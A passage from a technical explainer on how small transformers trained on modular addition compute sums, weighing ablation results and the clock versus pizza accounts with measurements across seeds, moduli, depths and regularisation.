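| Neurons: only the part along W_L's ten directions | 1.19 × 10⁻⁷ | +0.7 |
| Neurons: everything except those ten directions | 5.27 | lead lost |
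| Everything except the skip connection | 9.12 × 10⁻⁷ | −1.3 |

Replacing 433 neurons with their polynomials raised the loss by 3%. When Balcells made a similar replacement, the loss fell by 7%, to 1.87 × 10⁻⁷. Both changes in loss correspond to tiny changes in lead, so whatever else these neurons' activations contain has almost no effect on the network's performance.

The other 79 neurons also contribute, since the loss rose about sixfold, to 1.12 × 10⁻⁶, when Balcells left them out as well. These neurons seem to be active for every pair, in which case ReLU passes on their input unchanged. They could be carrying sum waves that attention produced at frequencies 35 and 52, but neither analysis tests this. Nanda acknowledged in a later review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* that some details of the network were never fully understood.

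The activations for one pair are 512 numbers, which form a point in a 512-dimensional space. To test whether W_L's ten directions are sufficient, the team projected the activations onto them, which keeps the part that W_L reads as waves at the key frequencies and discards the rest. This halved the loss. To test whether the directions are necessary, the team removed only that part, and the loss rose to 5.27, above the chance level of 4.73.

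The remaining logits can produce a loss worse than chance without being large. Random logits with a standard deviation of about 1 would give a loss of roughly 5.2.

Removing the skip connection did not change the main network's accuracy. Nanda and colleagues repeated the test on networks trained with other settings, replacing the connection's output with its average. Accuracy again stayed the same in the one-layer networks but fell from 99.6% to 98.7% in the two-layer transformers, so the skip connection seems to matter slightly more in the deeper networks.

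### Why deleting components can lower the loss

Deleting most of the components of a network's logits can lower its loss because the pairs with the smallest leads dominate the average loss, as with the five-wave formula. Suppose every pair had a lead of 20, and noise then raised half of the leads to 22 and lowered the other half to 18. The average lead would still be 20, but the average loss would be 3.8 times as high. Deleting the noise would cut the loss by 73%, close to the 70% drop in the 40-component test.

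Some of the noise may be left over from memorisation. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which extends the analysis to other mathematical operations, describes how noise from the memorised solution interferes with the general algorithm during training until weight decay removes it. The ReLU neurons are another likely source because their unwanted harmonics cancel only approximately, so the network would have some noise even if it had never memorised anything.

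Balcells found that when only the sum waves were kept, the loss was the same on the training pairs as on all pairs, and took this as a sign that the sum waves belong only to the general solution. But this result is almost guaranteed, because once the logits depend only on a + b, all pairs with the same sum have the same loss, and the training set contains about the same mix of sums as the full table.

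Nanda and colleagues made the same deletions in earlier versions of the network to get two measures of progress that change well before the test loss falls.

### Confidence and accuracy

Deleting the noise improves the loss only by making the network more confident in answers that were already right. There were no wrong answers to correct, since a single one among the 8,939 test pairs would raise the average loss to at least 7.8 × 10⁻⁵, more than 300 times the main network's actual loss.

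These gains in confidence are also modest. Multiplying all the original logits by 1.06 would lower the loss about as much as keeping only the 40 components did. But the ablation does not amplify anything, so its gain must come from removing the other components.

If the 70% fall in loss is important, so is the nearly fourfold rise from removing the skip connection, because the two changes are about the same size in terms of lead. It is more informative that deleting over 99% of the components does not hurt the network's performance, while deleting the ten directions destroys it.

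### Different computations behind the same logits

Ablating the logits cannot show how the network produced them, because the ablation acts after the network has finished computing. A product formed in attention and one formed by ReLU can lead to the same wave in the logits. The neuron tests cannot distinguish between these two mechanisms either, because they change the activations after both attention and ReLU have acted.

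The 40-component test also cannot rule out the pizza account. In the simplest version of that account, the difference factor multiplies each wave in the logits, which adds waves in a and in b at twice the key frequency. The five doubled frequencies are equivalent to 28, 43, 31, 29 and 9. None of these is a key frequency, so the test would delete the added waves and leave clean sum waves at about 64% of their strength. A network that followed the pizza account could therefore also improve after the deletion.

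One of the doubled frequencies, 31, is the unexplained sixth frequency in the main network's embedding. It is the double of 41, the frequency with the largest group of neurons, so it might supply the smaller double-frequency wave that Yip and colleagues found in similar networks, which helps cancel the false support for the answers 2a and 2b. This could also be a coincidence, since a frequency picked at random from the 51 non-key ones would be the double of a key frequency about one time in ten.

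Deleting frequency 31 from W_E and rerunning the whole network would be a better test than deleting it from the logits. The false support and the wave that cancels it both appear in the logits at frequency 31, so deleting that frequency there would remove both and would not settle the question.

### Keeping only what the hypothesis predicts

Some tests keep only terms already in the clock account, which can make the tests easier to pass. The Fourier transform also uses the logits for every pair, including the training pairs, so the cleaned logits for an unseen pair depend partly on answers the network may have memorised.

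A lookup table that raises the right logit by 20 for the 30% of pairs in the training set and does nothing for the rest has learned nothing about addition. Keeping only the part of its logits of the form Σ α_k cos(w_k(a+b−c)) at the five key frequencies leaves five weak waves with positive coefficients. These all peak at the right answer for every pair, so the filtered table would reach 100% accuracy, even on pairs outside the training set.

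Each of the table's waves would have a strength of only about 0.11, so the loss would still be about 4.2, which is barely better than chance. The main network's low losses after cleaning are therefore evidence for the account.

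## Whether trained networks add angles or average points

The ablations show that the main network depends on waves in a + b at its key frequencies, but not how it produces those waves. In the clock account, the network multiplies sines and cosines to add the two angles. In the pizza account, which Zhong and colleagues proposed for some closely related networks, it averages the two points and then doubles the angle of the midpoint. Both accounts start from the same circular embedding and end with the same kind of readout, so they differ only in the middle of the computation.

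### What each account predicts

| | Clock account | Pizza account |
|---|---|---|
| Point formed from a and b | On the circle, at the angle for a + b | Inside the circle, halfway between the two points |
| Non-linear operation needed | Multiplication | Absolute value |
| Logit for c at one frequency | cos(w(a+b−c)) | Difference factor × cos(w(a+b−c)) |
| Pairs with opposite points | As easy as any other pair | Almost no signal |

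The name "pizza" comes from the shape of the regions inside the circle. For each sum, all the midpoints lie on one line through the centre, and the area closest to that line forms two opposite slices.

The pairs 60 + 60 and 70 + 50 both give 7 (mod 113), but the clock and pizza formulas give the right answer different logits only for the second pair. If the waves at the main network's five key frequencies all have a strength of 1, the clock formula gives a logit of 5 for both pairs. The pizza formula also gives 5 for 60 + 60, where the two points coincide. It gives only 2.6 for 70 + 50, because the two points are far apart at most of the frequencies and nearly opposite at k = 14.

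With an even modulus, the pizza method fails completely when the two inputs are opposite points on the circle. On a 12-hour clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, which doesn't distinguish their sums, 8 and 10. With an odd modulus, no two points are exactly opposite, and a pizza network without any noise would still rank the right answer first. But with P = 59, the modulus Zhong and colleagues used, the difference factor can be as low as 0.027, and small errors elsewhere in the network can outweigh such a weak signal.

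Zhong and colleagues proved that the difference factor, cos(w(a−b)/2), is a factor of any function that is symmetric in a and b and is a sum of waves at one frequency w, each depending on a or b alone. They therefore identify a pizza network by the pattern in its logits, regardless of its exact circuit.

Descriptions of the clock account differ over where the multiplication happens. Zhong and colleagues consider attention's ability to multiply crucial, while Yip and colleagues say the MLP multiplies. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) assigns the step to attention and the MLP together, as Nanda and colleagues did, and still describes their network as using the clock algorithm. The difference matters because the main challenge to the clock account is aimed at the version in which attention completes the addition.

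### Gradient symmetricity

Zhong and colleagues compared two one-layer transformers trained with P = 59, one with constant attention and one with trainable attention. Both learned circular embeddings and could add, so the team needed measures other than accuracy to tell them apart.

The first measure uses gradients. The gradient of a logit with respect to the embedding of a is a list of numbers showing how fast the logit changes as each entry of that embedding changes. Gradient symmetricity compares this list with the corresponding one for b:

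gradient symmetricity = average over (a, b, c) of the cosine similarity between the two gradients of the logit for c

Cosine similarity is 1 when two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. A pizza network uses only the sum of the two embeddings, so making the same small change to either one has the same effect, and the score is 1, or 100%.

The clock formula multiplies coordinates of a by coordinates of b, so the gradient for one number depends on the other. For a single frequency w, the gradient with respect to the point for a has angle w(c − b), and the gradient with respect to the point for b has angle w(c − a). Their cosine similarity is cos(w(a − b)), which averages to zero over all pairs, so an ideal clock would score 0%.

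The constant-attention network scored 99.37% and the trainable-attention network 33.36%. The first score is what the pizza account predicts. The second is too low for a network that only averages, but well above the ideal score for the clock. Zhong and colleagues averaged over 100 random triples, and for an ideal clock with three equally strong circles the sampling error would be only about 4 percentage points, too small to explain the gap. Something in the trainable-attention network treats the two inputs more alike than pure angle addition would.

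### Distance irrelevance

The second measure looks at the logit of the correct answer for every pair and asks how much of its variation remains among pairs with the same difference d = a − b:

distance irrelevance = (average over d of the standard deviation among pairs with difference d) ÷ (standard deviation over all pairs)

In an ideal pizza network, the correct logit depends only on a − b, so it is the same for all pairs with the same difference, and the score is 0. If the difference has no influence on the correct logit, the score is close to 1. Zhong and colleagues consider scores up to 0.4 typical of the pizza algorithm and higher scores typical of the clock.

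The constant-attention network scored 0.17 and the trainable-attention network 0.85. The square of each score is roughly the share of the variance in the correct logits that the input difference a − b leaves unexplained, so a − b explains about 97% of the variance with constant attention and about 28% with trainable attention.

Both numbers are shares of the variation in the correct logit. An ideal clock gives the same correct logit for every pair, so the formula would divide zero by zero. A real clock network gets a high score because its logits contain some noise unrelated to a − b. The measure therefore detects pizza-like logits well, but a high score gives little information about which other method the network uses.

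### Isolating single circles

When a network uses several circles, one can compensate for the weaknesses of another. Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles by replacing the embedding matrix with just two of its principal components, the directions along which the embeddings vary most, and leaving the rest of the network unchanged.

With one circle, the constant-attention network's accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as the pizza account predicts, and it got 32.8% of all pairs right. Low accuracy is expected because, on a single circle of 59 points, the correct answer's score exceeds its neighbours' by only 0.6% of the wave's amplitude, and the difference factor shrinks that margin further. The trainable-attention network's accuracy did not vary with a − b. With six principal components, enough for three circles, the constant-attention network reached 91.4% accuracy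 and the trainable-attention network reached 100%.

The isolated logits also allow a direct comparison of the two formulas. For the constant-attention network, the fractions of variance explained were:

| Isolated circle | Clock formula | Pizza formula |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency 17 | 75.41% | 99.18% |
| Frequency 3 | 75.62% | 99.18% |
| Frequency 44 | 75.38% | 99.28% |

The results are strong evidence that this network's logits have the pizza form, even though the clock formula scores 75%. The two formulas overlap so heavily that, by the scoring method Zhong and colleagues used, the clock formula would explain about 80% of the logits of a perfect pizza network.

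The evidence for a clock in the trainable-attention network is less direct. Zhong and colleagues do not make the same comparison of formulas for it. They found that, with one circle isolated, its correct logits varied with a + b, which neither formula predicts. They suggest that the network adds the angles almost without noise but reads out the answer imperfectly from a single circle.

Trainable attention does not guarantee clock-like logits either. After several tries, Zhong and colleagues produced a network with trainable attention that scored 0.156 for distance irrelevance and 99.5% for gradient symmetricity, well within the pizza range. In another such network, a pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and gradually faded. They also suggest that a single network could use the clock on some circles and the pizza on others.

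### First-degree waves in the first layer

The challenge to the clock account came from fitting simple formulas to the neurons' inputs, the values that reach them before ReLU. McCracken and colleagues found that in networks with one hidden layer, a wave in a plus a wave in b at the same frequency fits most neurons well:

cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)

The paper calls a neuron of this form a simple neuron. Its input is first-degree, meaning it contains no products of a wave in a with a wave in b. The result held for transformers with constant attention, transformers with trainable attention and networks without attention. In deeper transformers, second-degree waves such as cos(w(a+b)) also appeared, but only from the second layer onwards.

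McCracken and colleagues then replaced the neurons with their fitted formulas and checked the network's accuracy. They trained ten networks for each combination of learning rate and weight decay, and for many combinations all ten kept 100% accuracy. For single-layer transformers with trainable attention, this suggests that the network can get every answer right without any products from attention. However, accuracy is a lenient test, because the right answer can lose much of its lead over the wrong ones and still rank first. The change in loss would show more clearly how much the discarded terms mattered.

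A single wave also fitted better in wider networks. The team trained 500 networks of each kind at each of several widths, starting at 512 neurons, and found that more neurons contained a second frequency in the narrower networks. The main network has 512 neurons, the narrowest width in this comparison.

*Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, by Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues, contrasts these first-degree fits with the degree-2 polynomials that Nanda and colleagues fitted to the main network. The two results are compatible, because McCracken and colleagues fitted the values before ReLU and Nanda and colleagues fitted the values after it. If a neuron receives only the midpoint, its input is purely first-degree, and ReLU adds the second-degree terms. The degree-2 fits therefore do not show that attention has already multiplied anything.

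### A disc instead of a circle

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues extended the argument by studying all the neurons at one frequency together. Each pair (a, b) gives this group a list of inputs, one per neuron, which they treated as a point in space. The points for all pairs would lie on a circle if attention had completed the clock's angle addition, but would fill a disc if it had only averaged.

The team compared the two kinds of transformer with two simpler networks that have no attention. One adds the embeddings of a and b before the first layer, so its points should form a disc. The other joins the embeddings end to end, which keeps the two angles separate. Its points should form a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface with one angle for each number. The torus needs four dimensions here.

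For one frequency in each network, they measured the share of variance along each principal component. In both transformers and in the network that adds embeddings, two components held more than 99% of the variance and the points formed a disc. In the network that joins embeddings, four components held about 25% each, as expected of a torus. Zhong and colleagues had trained and published both transformers, one of which was their example of a clock.

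The number of components alone cannot rule out the clock, because a circle also fits in two dimensions. The evidence against the clock is that some points lie in the middle of the disc, where opposite pairs have their midpoints. If attention had already moved every pair to the edge, no points should be there.

To find out how common this is, the team trained 703 networks of each of the four kinds, also with a modulus of 59, and recorded the pair (a, b) at which each neuron was most active. In both kinds of transformer, these pairs clustered near the diagonal a = b. The maximum mean discrepancy, which is zero for identical distributions, was 0.034 between the two kinds of transformer, while their discrepancies from the network that joins embeddings were 0.199 and 0.172. The difference between the transformers was small but too large to be due to chance.

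They also counted the holes in the shapes at each layer to distinguish discs, which have none, from circles, which have one. They used 100 random seeds for each type of transformer and depth. In both types, the first layer usually produced a disc, and the shape became more like a circle in later layers and the logits. The networks' output was therefore something like the clock's representation of the sum, which was absent from the first layer's inputs.

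Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also summed the activations of all the neurons in a group. The total was largest near a = b in both transformers, so they inferred that both transformers' logits must depend on a − b. This does not follow, because the logits depend on weighted sums in which much of the activation cancels. A smaller wave at twice the frequency, like the one Yip and colleagues found, can also strengthen the correct logit where the main signal is weak.

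### The theorem and its premises

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues support these measurements with a theorem about a group of at least two neurons that share a frequency. It has three main premises:

- Every neuron in the group is a simple neuron before ReLU.
- The phases φ₁ and φ₂, which vary with the random start and course of training, have the same distribution.
- The possible pairs of phases cover a region with positive area.

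If the two phases are always equal, each neuron's input is a weighted sum of the midpoint's two coordinates, so the group forms a disc. Otherwise, the inputs use all four coordinates of the two separate points, and the group forms a torus. The clock would form a circle instead, and the team concludes that the clock circuit, though possible in theory, "does not occur naturally in practice".

The first premise, that neurons are simple, rules out the clock by itself. A simple neuron's input is the sum of one wave in a and one in b. This sum is orthogonal to every wave in a + b, so it cannot contain the summed angle, whatever the phases. The case against the clock is therefore as strong as the evidence that neurons are simple. The other premises are needed only to decide between the disc and the torus.

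That evidence is good but incomplete for networks with trainable attention, the ones for which people proposed the clock. In an appendix, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues report that some first-layer neurons in these networks receive a second-degree wave in the sum on top of the first-degree waves. These neurons produce patches of activity away from the diagonal, which appear in no other kind of network the team studied. The team describes attention as a weak non-linearity that cannot supply this wave to every neuron. Even if that is right, the first premise holds only approximately in these networks.

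Equal phase distributions are plausible, since a + b = b + a. To test this, the team estimated each neuron's phases from the location of its peak, which already assumes that the neuron is simple. The peak's location also reveals little about attention's products. If a neuron takes its input from one head, that input is a weighted average of a value for a and a value for b, and an average cannot exceed the larger of the two. The neuron can therefore always reach its maximum when both numbers are the residue with the highest value, which puts a peak on the diagonal however strongly the attention weights vary. The team also estimated phases from the centre of each neuron's activity, which takes the whole pattern into account, and got similar results.

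The third premise needs a small correction. If φ₁ and φ₂ are always equal, the possible pairs lie on a line, which has no area, so the disc case contradicts the premise. The proof only requires the shared phase to vary continuously, so the conclusion still holds if the premise is changed to say that.

In real networks the two phases are close but not identical, so the theorem strictly assigns these networks to the torus, though the disc is still a good approximation. For simple neurons, when two components contain 99% of the variance, a neuron's phases typically differ by less than about 11 degrees, or two of the 59 positions on the circle.

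### How far the challenge reaches

These results may not apply to the main network, because the training differed. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained on 90% of the pairs, in batches of 59, while Nanda and colleagues trained on 30%, with all the training pairs in every batch. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues also used a light weight penalty, with a coefficient of 0.000025 for trainable attention, compared with a weight decay of 1 in the main network. The two methods apply the penalty differently, so the ratio of these numbers is not meaningful. If heavy weight decay helps turn early pizza-like patterns into clock-like ones, light weight decay could leave more networks at the pizza stage.

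This objection applies to the survey of 703 networks but not to the disc in the published clock example. Zhong and colleagues trained that network on 80% of the pairs, in full batches and with a weight decay of 2, and its neurons' inputs still formed a disc, at least at the one frequency shown. Light regularisation therefore cannot explain the disc, although the training fraction and modulus differ from those of the main network.

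The 2023 measures are a stronger objection to the claim that the two kinds of transformer are the same. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues recomputed both measures for their own networks, using every triple (a, b, c) for the gradients instead of a sample of 100. The maximum mean discrepancy between the two kinds of transformer was 0.775 for gradient symmetricity and 0.208 for distance irrelevance. In their table they describe the first as a very strong difference, but in the text they conclude that the two kinds are very close under all metrics. The scores overlapped, and neither measure could classify every network correctly, but the groups clearly differed on average.

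Still, a difference on these measures is not evidence of multiplication in attention. The network that joins its embeddings end to end has no attention, yet it had low gradient symmetricity and high distance irrelevance, the pattern that Zhong and colleagues associate with the clock. They had already noticed very high distance irrelevance in a network of this kind. Its neurons can have different phases for a and b, and when these phases are independent and evenly distributed, the dependence on a − b averages out. The measures therefore show that many networks with trainable attention are not plain pizzas, but those networks may not be clocks either.

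The main network provides the best evidence that attention multiplies. Its fitted attention weights show that heads 0 and 2 form products at frequencies 35 and 52. If a head copies the cosine and the sine equally strongly, the plain average of the two points makes up about 74% of the variance in its output, as estimated from those weights. The wave in a + b makes up about 13%, and waves in 2a, 2b and a − b make up the rest. A first-degree formula would probably be the best simple description of the neurons at these frequencies too, even though the heads do form products.

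Such products could also pass the two-component test. A head's output is a weighted average of two copied points, so varying the weights only moves it along the straight line between them, which lies in the plane of the circle. Heads that copy a frequency into the same plane would therefore give the neurons two-dimensional input whether or not they multiply. With a plain average, the outputs for all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre of the circle, and varying weights move them off that line.

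Attention alone could not complete the clock's addition in these networks. Its products are zero when a = b, so it could supply the angle 2wa for those pairs only if the embedding also contained a wave at twice the frequency. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues are therefore right that the neurons' inputs do not form a clock circle, but Nanda and colleagues had attributed the multiplication to attention and the MLP together. The *Unifying* abstract is close to this position, since it describes first-degree pizza neurons in the first layer and second-degree clock terms in later layers and in the logits.

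### Deciding the question for the main network

The main network's logits are closer to the clock's formula than to the pizza's. Five plain cosine waves explain 95% of the logits' variance, but would explain only about 81% if the strength of each wave varied with a − b as much as it does in a pure pizza network. Even if such variation accounted for all of the remaining 5%, the strength of the waves would vary only about half as much as in a pure pizza network.

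But a pizza network could also produce such logits if it had a large enough compensating wave at twice the frequency. The largest part of the difference factor's variation is a single wave in a − b. Cancelling a little over half of that wave would raise the share explained by the plain cosine waves from 81% to 95%, and cancelling all of it would raise it to about 99%. So we can't tell from the logits alone how the main network adds.

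A decisive test would separate the two sources of the sum waves inside the network, one key frequency at a time. Head 2 is a good place to start, because fixing its attention weights at 0.5 would remove the products at frequency 52 and hardly affect the other frequencies. The test would compare the strength of the frequency-52 wave in the logits before and after the change. If the strength stays about the same, averaging followed by ReLU produces most of the wave, but if it collapses, the network depends on attention's products. The same test on head 0 would distinguish the two sources at frequency 35.

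The reverse test would keep the products but remove the angle doubling by replacing ReLU(x) with its linear half, x/2, in the neurons for one frequency. Only the sum waves that attention had already formed would remain. Both tests should also record how the remaining wave varies with a − b, because averaging gives its strongest signal when a = b, where attention's products vanish.

The reverse test should remove the sum waves almost entirely at frequencies 14, 41 and 42, where attention seems to supply no clear products. If the waves survived at 35 and 52, the main network would be a hybrid of the kind Zhong and colleagues thought possible, averaging points at the first three frequencies and partly adding angles at the other two.

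## Other seeds, primes, depths and training methods

Most of the evidence so far comes from one network, with P = 113 and one random seed. Like this one, other networks trained on modular addition nearly always rely on a few frequencies and have logits that are mostly sum waves at those frequencies. They differ in which frequencies they use, how many they use and how well the clock formula fits.

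### Four other seeds

Nanda and colleagues trained four more networks that differed from the main network only in their random seed. Each learned three or four key frequencies, compared with the main network's five. Deleting these frequencies from the logits raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, above the chance level of 4.73. Keeping only these frequencies lowered the loss from about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to about 6 × 10⁻⁸.

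The table compares all five networks. The combined strength is the total amplitude of the sum waves that W_L reads from the neurons. The lead is calculated from the amplitudes of those waves using the clock formula, and is in the same units.

| Network | Key frequencies | Combined strength | Lead | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Main | 14, 35, 41, 42, 52 | 262 | 132 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Seed 1 | 2, 9, 19, 31 | 351 | 135 | 2.07 × 10⁻⁷ |
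| Seed 2 | 40, 44, 53 | 595 | 131 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Seed 3 | 31, 45, 49, 52 | 344 | 135 | 2.05 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Seed 4 | 17, 32, 42, 51 | 349 | 135 | 2.33 × 10⁻⁷ |

Seed 2 has only three waves, which separate the right answer from the wrong ones less well, and their total strength is more than twice that of the main network's waves. Yet the formula gives all five networks the same lead to within about 3%, which fits their similar losses. Such close agreement would be unlikely if the formula described the networks badly.

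Frequencies 31, 42 and 52 each appear in two of the networks. Five random sets of these sizes would have about three such repeats on average, so the repeats are not evidence that some frequencies are more likely to be learned than others.

### Different results from the same seed

Training runs with the same seed can end with different frequencies. 575-lab's *Grokking on modular addition* provides public checkpoints (saved copies of the weights) from two complete training runs, one with P = 53 and one with P = 113. The P = 113 run, whose set-up is nearly the same as the main network's, ended with frequencies 21, 26, 34 and 44 and a test accuracy of 100%. An earlier run with the same settings, seed and training pairs ended with those four frequencies plus 6, and a test accuracy of 99.84%. 575-lab attributes the difference to rounding errors, which vary because a graphics processor can add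 the same numbers in a different order each time, and which are amplified over 40,000 updates.

In the published run, frequency 6 grew to 2.8% of the embedding's variation by epoch 9,000, then shrank to 0.1% by epoch 15,000. The final number of frequencies therefore depends partly on which ones survive training. The circle for frequency 34 was clean by epoch 4,100, while the other three became clean between epochs 8,400 and 10,300, around the time test accuracy rose.

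### How the networks combine two points

Fuentes, Riera and Allende-Cid (2026), in *Nonconformal Distortion and Local Orientation Reversal in the Fourier Circuit*, compared the main network with other runs using a measurement that bears on whether the networks use the clock or pizza algorithm. For one frequency at a time, they held the point for *b* fixed, moved the point for *a* slightly in every direction, and measured how the MLP's output at that frequency changed.

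If the network multiplied complex numbers, as in the clock account, moving the input around a small circle would move the output around a circle too. In an ideal pizza network, the output would trace an ellipse twice as long as it is wide, because the network doubles the midpoint's angle but leaves its distance from the centre unchanged. In the main network, the median ratio of length to width was 1.87 at k = 41, 2.06 at k = 14, 2.27 at k = 35, 2.28 at k = 52 and 2.61 at k = 42. All five are closer to the pizza value of 2 than to the clock value of 1, even at frequencies 35 and 52, where attention supplies products.

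This supports the view that the main network mostly averages the points and then doubles the angle. But the test feeds in one frequency at a time, so it leaves out any wave at twice that frequency that could make the full logits depend less on a − b.

Fuentes and colleagues repeated the measurement on the five strongest embedding frequencies in each of six runs. Of the 30 median distortions, 22 fell in the main network's range and four were far outside it. The team selected frequencies by their size in the embedding, not in W_L, so some of the outliers may be frequencies that the network hardly uses, like frequency 31 in the main network.

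### A wider survey

Nanda and colleagues also varied the share of pairs used for training, the modulus, the depth and the type of regularisation. The table shows how well the clock formula fits the logits of the networks that generalised. The dropout rate is the probability of switching off each neuron at a training step.

| Setting | Networks | Key frequencies in each | Logit FVE |
|---|---|---|---|
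| 40% of pairs | 1 | 4 | 94.9% |
| 50% of pairs | 1 | 5 | 91.2% |
| 60% of pairs | 1 | 4 | 96.4% |
| 70% of pairs | 1 | 3 | 99.0% |
| 80% of pairs | 1 | 2 | 63.9% |
| 90% of pairs | 1 | 4 | 98.6% |
| P = 53 | 5 | 3–4 | 88.5–98.2% |
| P = 109 | 5 | 4–5 | 95.2–98.5% |
| Two layers | 5 | 3–5 | 84.0–91.8% |
| Dropout rate 0.5 | 3 | 5–7 | 86.1–89.4% |
| Dropout rate 0.2 | 3 | 8–9 | 71.3–74.2% |

When trained on 60% or more of the pairs, the networks generalised without grokking. They still learned a few frequencies, so the algorithm does not depend on a long period of memorisation.

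The modulus affects how much weight decay a network needs to generalise. At P = 53, networks trained on 30% of the pairs never generalised with the main network's weight decay of 1, but they did with a weight decay of 5. Nanda and colleagues suggest that a table of only 2,809 pairs is easy to memorise, so weight decay has to be stronger to favour the general solution. 575-lab's run at P = 53 generalised with a weight decay of 1, but it trained on half the pairs, which makes memorisation harder. At P = 401, networks trained on 30% of the pairs generalised immediately, though the survey does not list their frequencies.

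### Where the formula fits poorly

The network trained on 80% of the pairs has the lowest logit FVE, at 63.9%, but its loss is only 5.8 × 10⁻⁷. At its two key frequencies, 38 and 41, sum waves explain 94.1% of the variance in the weighted sums that W_L uses, so roughly a third of the variance in its logits must come from elsewhere. The paper does not identify the source. It could be weaker frequencies that did not count as key, or a shift common to all 113 candidates, which would not affect the answer.

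Two waves at frequencies 38 and 41, each with a strength of 1, give a lead of only 0.15, compared with 2.41 for the main network's five, so additional weaker frequencies would certainly help. However, *Feature Identification via the Empirical NTK* (2025) analyses a transformer that used only two frequencies, 1 and 12.

In the two-layer networks, the fit has no clear relation to performance. One network with a loss of 0.042 had a logit FVE of 91.4%, while another with a loss of 4.4 × 10⁻⁵ had 86.1%. Poor training alone is therefore unlikely to explain the lower figures. The fits to the weighted sums cover only the last layer's neurons, so they do not measure what the first layer contributes.

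The networks with light dropout have a different problem from the 80% network. Their sum waves are impure, explaining only 65% to 71% of the variance in the weighted sums, and their losses are between 0.20 and 0.45. Their embeddings are also dense, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.2, compared with 0.55 to 0.80 in the survey's networks with weight decay.

Nanda and colleagues speculate about two possible reasons: the dropout networks may have needed more training, and dropout may force a network to store information redundantly. They report no test of either. The networks with heavier dropout offer partial evidence against redundancy as the main cause of the poor logit fit, because the fit was better at a dropout rate of 0.5, when redundancy should have made it worse. Too little training is therefore a more likely cause. It explains the dense embeddings less well, since W_E stayed dense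 even in two networks whose loss had fallen below 10⁻⁸. Training the light-dropout networks for longer would test this explanation directly.

Networks trained with an L1 penalty, which pushes many weights to zero, did not grok. Nanda and colleagues speculate that this penalty concentrates the computation in a few neurons, while the Fourier algorithm must be spread over many.

### Binary and ternary weights

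In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, Li (2024) asked whether restricting weights to two values (binary) or three (ternary) would lead to a different algorithm. Li thought such networks might find a discrete method for adding that would be easier to understand than one based on waves.

With P = 113 and the same dimensions as the main network, the binary and ternary networks both grokked, and their embeddings and logits had a few prominent frequencies. Their spectra were noisier than those of an ordinary network, and polynomials in the waves of a single frequency fitted their neurons less well. The ternary network was less noisy than the binary one.

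The embedding and unembedding matrices kept their full precision because Li could not get the network to train otherwise. These matrices store the waves, so the experiment does not show that low-precision weights could store them. Li also could not determine whether the networks used the clock, the pizza or another related method.

### Looking up numbers before adding them

A larger network can reuse the same kind of adder inside a longer computation. In *Assign and Add*, Exoo, Bietti and Sous (2026) trained a two-layer transformer to add modulo 59 when either number could be replaced by a letter. For example, a sequence might set b to 17, and the model would later have to compute b + 19. They withheld about 30% of the number pairs from training, whether or not letters replaced the numbers.

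The network first learned to add plain numbers and only later to use the letters. In the finished network, the second attention layer finds the number assigned to each letter and copies it to the position of the equals sign. The MLP then adds the two numbers the same way whether they came from letters or appeared directly. Accuracy on the withheld pairs was 99.4%.

To isolate the adder, Exoo and colleagues added the vectors that the second attention layer copies from the two numbers, then passed the sum through the MLP and the unembedding. This gave the right answer for 99.94% of the 3,481 pairs. A plain sum contains no products, so the MLP must do the multiplying. The inputs to its neurons closely matched one wave in a plus one wave in b at the same frequency, as in the 703-network comparison. The detailed analysis covers only one training run, though the team expects other runs to give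 similar results.

Sum waves also appear in related tasks. *Unlocking Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Transformers via Recursive Latent Space Reasoning* (2025) found waves in x + y + z in a transformer that adds three numbers modulo 23. Nguyen's multiplication network used four frequencies once its numbers were in discrete-log order.

### How much of the hidden activity depends on the sum

The sum waves in a network's neurons can be much weaker than those in its logits. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, measured this with the Fourier fraction, the share of the variance in a layer's activations that depends only on a + b. They averaged each neuron's activation over all pairs with the same sum, then divided the variance of these averages by the total variance.

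The first experiment trained 20 networks with one hidden layer of 512 ReLU neurons, using P = 31 and 80% of the pairs. The Fourier fraction rose from about 0.02 to 0.12 as the networks began to generalise. The higher value is close to the sum wave's share in an ideal ReLU neuron, which is about 0.11.

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan also trained ten one-layer transformers on only 20% of the pairs, with P = 113 and a layout like the main network's but without biases. They replaced AdamW with updates whose length does not depend on the size of the gradient, and they rescaled the final vector before the unembedding. The Fourier fraction in the neurons ended at only 0.03 to 0.04. In the residual stream just after the neurons' output matrix, it rose by between 0.78 and 0.83 while the networks generalised.

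The output matrix is linear, so it must pick out the weak sum waves already in the neurons and cancel most of the rest, as the account of neurons with different phases predicts. When these transformers reached 50% accuracy on unseen pairs, 7 to 13 frequencies carried useful information about the sum. That is more than in any of the finished P = 113 networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with weight decay. Some of the 7 to 13 may disappear later in training, however, as frequency 6 did in 575-lab's run.

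## How much of the network's performance is explained

In the abstract of their 2023 paper, Nanda and colleagues write that they "fully reverse engineer the algorithm learned by these networks". The claim is about the algorithm, which may omit some details of the network. Whether "fully" is justified depends on what an explanation has to do. From least to most demanding, it might need to predict the network's answers, predict its logits, describe every component, or explain how each component works.

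### Predicting answers and logits

The clock formula predicts all the main network's answers, but so does assuming that the network adds correctly modulo 113. Since the main network makes no mistakes, its answers cannot show which method it uses. Networks that make mistakes are a better test. The three networks that Nanda and colleagues trained with light dropout each got about 0.4% of the unseen pairs wrong, or roughly 36 out of 8,939. The formula predicts none of these errors, because with positive strengths it always ranks the right answer first.

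The formula does much better on the main network's logits. With only five fitted numbers, it explains 95% of the variance in more than 1.4 million logits. If the right answer's logit leads by about 20, the unexplained part is typically about 3, by a rough calculation. That is too small to change the network's answers, but a change of 3 in the lead changes the loss on an input pair by a factor of 20.

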